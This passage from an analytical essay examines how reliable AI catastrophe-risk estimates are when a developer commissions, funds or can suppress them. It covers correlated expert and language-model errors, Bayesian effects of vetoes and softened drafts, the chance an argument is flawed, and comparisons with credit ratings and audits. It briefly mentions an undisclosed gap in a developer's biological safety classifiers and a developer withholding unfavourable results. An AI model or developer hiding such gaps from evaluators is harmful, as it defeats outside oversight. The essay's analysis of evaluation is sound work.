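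Researchers have measured how closely experts agree in other fields. In one study described in Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they measure agreement between opinions, and two perfect forecasters would agree completely without sharing any errors. But Broomell and Budescu attribute much of the agreement to similar training and common information, which can also produce shared errors. In their mathematical model, the correlation between the pieces of information affects agreement most. A modeller who replaces the client's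 uplift study with another of the same design may therefore gain less independence than it seems.

Using AI models as additional experts has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is higher among more capable models. SaferAI might therefore have gained little by simulating its five experts with five companies' models instead of with Claude alone. The paper also cites research in which people influenced by each other's estimates converged without becoming more accurate. If a developer's staff discuss a draft with the modeller before it is final, the two figures may be close mainly because of that discussion.

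### Reports that a client can hold back

A client who influences which results appear breaks the assumption that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a risk is low or high. An honest modeller with imperfect methods writes a reassuring report 90% of the time when the risk is low, and 20% of the time when it is high. After reading such a report, the reader should put the chance that the risk is low at

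(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If a reassuring report would appear 60% of the time even when the risk is high, the same calculation gives only 60%, though the two reports could be identical word for word.

A veto produces the second situation only when the client can also commission another study. If a client commissions a single study and can only publish or withhold it, a reassuring report appears exactly when the modeller writes one, and the answer is still 82%. But a client who hires up to four modellers in turn, and publishes the first reassuring report, will get one 59% of the time when the risk is high (1 − 0.8⁴), provided that the modellers make their mistakes independently.

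One modeller is enough if it knows that the client will suppress an alarming draft. If the modeller softens half of its alarming drafts until the client accepts them, reassuring reports appear 60% of the time when the risk is high (20% that were reassuring from the start plus 40% that were softened). Both practices also make reassuring reports a little more common when the risk is low, so the reader's belief is 61–63% instead of 60%.

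Readers who know that a study exists can also learn something when it isn't published. In the single-study case, the client withholds the report 80% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low, so a reader who sees no report should lower the probability of low risk from 50% to 11%. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* makes a similar argument about debates, in which an advocate who stops arguing may have run out of evidence. Studies also go unpublished for other reasons, such as delays or security. If 30% of them never appear whatever they found, a missing report lowers the probability only to 30%. If readers don't know about the commission, they can't learn anything from a missing report, so it mattered that Anthropic let METR announce its reviews while they were under way.

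An unwelcome finding from a dependent modeller usually deserves more weight than a welcome one. In the second situation, alarming reports appear 40% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low, so an alarming report lowers the reader's probability that the risk is low from 50% to 20%. The reassuring report raised it by only ten points. Deloitte's warning about Claude Opus 4 was therefore better evidence than a reassurance from Deloitte would have been.

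A warning from a dependent modeller is stronger evidence than the same warning from an independent one only if pressure from the client mostly removes weak warnings. In this example, an independent modeller's warning would have cut the belief in low risk to 11%. Suppose dependent modellers resist the client only when they have very good evidence, so that alarming reports appear 40% of the time when the risk is high but 1% when it is low. A dependent modeller's warning then cuts the belief to about 2%. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a modeller who would benefit from alarm or has already campaigned against the activity.

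### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an unbiased modeller can make a mistake that leaves a very small probability meaningless. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a hypothetical election model that gives the incumbent less than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. A sensible reader would be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because the model is far more likely than one in a billion to be wrong.

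Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to catastrophes. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report can supply only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is one in a thousand. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

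One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

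The main example is particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started running at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated. For the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support.

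The Brookhaven argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Moon and stars had survived similar natural collisions, but observers can exist only where their own planet has survived, whether such disasters are rare or common. Two researchers corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many such cases in mathematics and cites an editor's remark that most new results were true although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. If risk models fail in the same way, P(X | not A) may be tiny. But according to the same essay, wrong methods in psychology usually lead to wrong results, and a chain of guesses about terrorists is surely closer to psychology than to mathematics.

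P(X | not A) is the weakest part of the method because it is so hard to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. If their one in a thousand were one in a million, the total would fall from one in a million to two in a billion. In practice, P(X | not A) is roughly the probability the reader would give if the report did not exist. People disagree enormously about that probability for AI, so two readers can accept the same report, agree on the chance that it is flawed, and still reach very different answers.

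They answer several other objections more convincingly. One is that greater uncertainty could lower a risk estimate, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another is that their own argument might be wrong, but even with a 90% chance that it is, the estimate rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Critics also worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply would not help a developer, because there are plausible ways for a capable AI model to cause harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that worries about being frightened by tiny probabilities don't apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

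Model error matters less for the published AI risk models than it would for a model that claimed a very small risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that GovAI's model is badly wrong and that, if it is, the annual chance of an epidemic is 1%. Today's estimate then rises from 0.15% to about 0.24%, well within Righetti's range. The same assumptions would raise a claimed risk of one in a million to about one in a thousand. Anthropic's "very low" rating has no number, so readers can't tell which of these corrections is closer to the one it needs.

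An outsider can reduce the correction by supplying a second argument that would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. But if half of the first argument's failures come from an input that the second also uses, both fail at least 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that any black holes it produced would be harmless. The first was that the black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably also be unable to lose their electric charge, and black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars for billions of years shows that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The second and third arguments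 each cover the case where the previous one is wrong, whereas running the same risk model again would not cover a flaw in that model.

### Comparing the cases

| Work | Who chose the question | Who supplied the data | Who paid | Who controlled publication | Could outcomes test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons consultants | Anthropic | Anthropic, plus the consultants' expertise | Anthropic, presumably | Anthropic | Not for catastrophes |
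| METR's review of the automated research section | Anthropic made the claim under review | Anthropic, plus METR's own tests | METR's funders | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Partly, from public use of the model |
| GovAI's bioterrorism model | GovAI | Public records and experts | No known client | GovAI | Only some steps, such as laboratory success |
| SaferAI's cyberattack models | SaferAI | Public tests, experts and Claude | No developer | SaferAI | Yes, for common attacks |
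| Gryphon's pandemic study | NSABB | Published studies and laboratory staff | NIH | NIH managed it, with a public draft before the decision | Accident rates, but not pandemics |
| RMS's 2006 hurricane rates | RMS | Storm records and scientists whom RMS chose | Insurers and reinsurers | RMS | Yes, but slowly |
| Gujarat audits, old rules | The state | The auditor | The plant | The auditor reported to the plant and the board | Yes, within days |
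| CDO ratings | The issuer's bank asked for a rating | The issuer chose the debts, and the agency the assumptions | The issuer | The agency, but the bank could go elsewhere | Yes, after some years |
| British insurance transfers | The court's rules | Mostly the insurers | Usually the insurers | The expert reported to the court | Rarely, because few insurers fail |

How closely the errors in two estimates are correlated depends largely on where the data came from. METR's agreement with Anthropic was informative mainly because METR had tested the model itself. RMS's four scientists had the access they needed, but they had all learned from much the same history of storms. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four together provided about as much information as 1.2 independent experts.

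Payment and control over publication affect how far a client can filter the results. The old Gujarat audits and the CDO ratings look worst by that standard. They also had the most testable results, so researchers could show that the reports favoured the client.

Estimates of AI catastrophe are at the other extreme. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts them with estimates of asteroid risk, where enough observations will eventually bring people to agree, whatever they believed at first. Suppose a reader thinks rates of 0.02 and 0.1 successful attacks a year are equally likely. Ten years without a successful attack would raise their belief in the lower rate from 50% to only 69%. The developer will have replaced its AI model many times by then, so for most decisions the reader has to rely on guesses about correlation and filtering.

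### Finding errors without new data

The correlation formula measures how much weight a reader should give an outsider's agreement. It doesn't apply when the outsider finds a mistake, because the reader should then replace the old estimate instead of averaging it with the new one. If a modeller shows that the developer's estimate of 0.02 attacks a year should be 0.04, because AI will also lead more people to attempt attacks, an average of 0.03 would keep half of the error. Readers can check the modeller's reasoning even if they distrust whoever paid for it.

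One of METR's best criticisms of Anthropic was that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. Anthropic had omitted this scenario, and an outsider with different training may notice such an omission more easily than the developer's staff.

An outsider can also correct understated uncertainty, which can affect a decision even when the central estimate stays the same. Suppose a developer reports a central estimate of 0.02 attacks a year, with a 90% range of 0.01 to 0.04, and has promised not to release a model above 0.05. If the distribution is lognormal, the chance that the true rate is above the limit is about 1.5%. An outsider who knows how poor the evidence is might widen the range to between 0.002 and 0.2. The chance of exceeding the limit is then about 26%, and the average rate rises from 0.022 to 0.053, which is above the limit.

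Even the most skilled outside modeller could not have found the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers. The modeller could have widened the range to allow for unknown gaps, but would have had no reason to choose a factor of six over a factor of two. The same is true of a fact that a developer knows and withholds, such as a second uplift trial with a worse result. Every estimate built on the developer's disclosures would contain the same error, so the errors in that part of the calculation would have a correlation of 1.

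Asking questions can sometimes get past this limit, as METR's question to Anthropic about training pressure did. An outsider who asks the right question can learn a fact the developer has overlooked, but needs records or witnesses outside the developer's control to learn one the developer is determined to hide.
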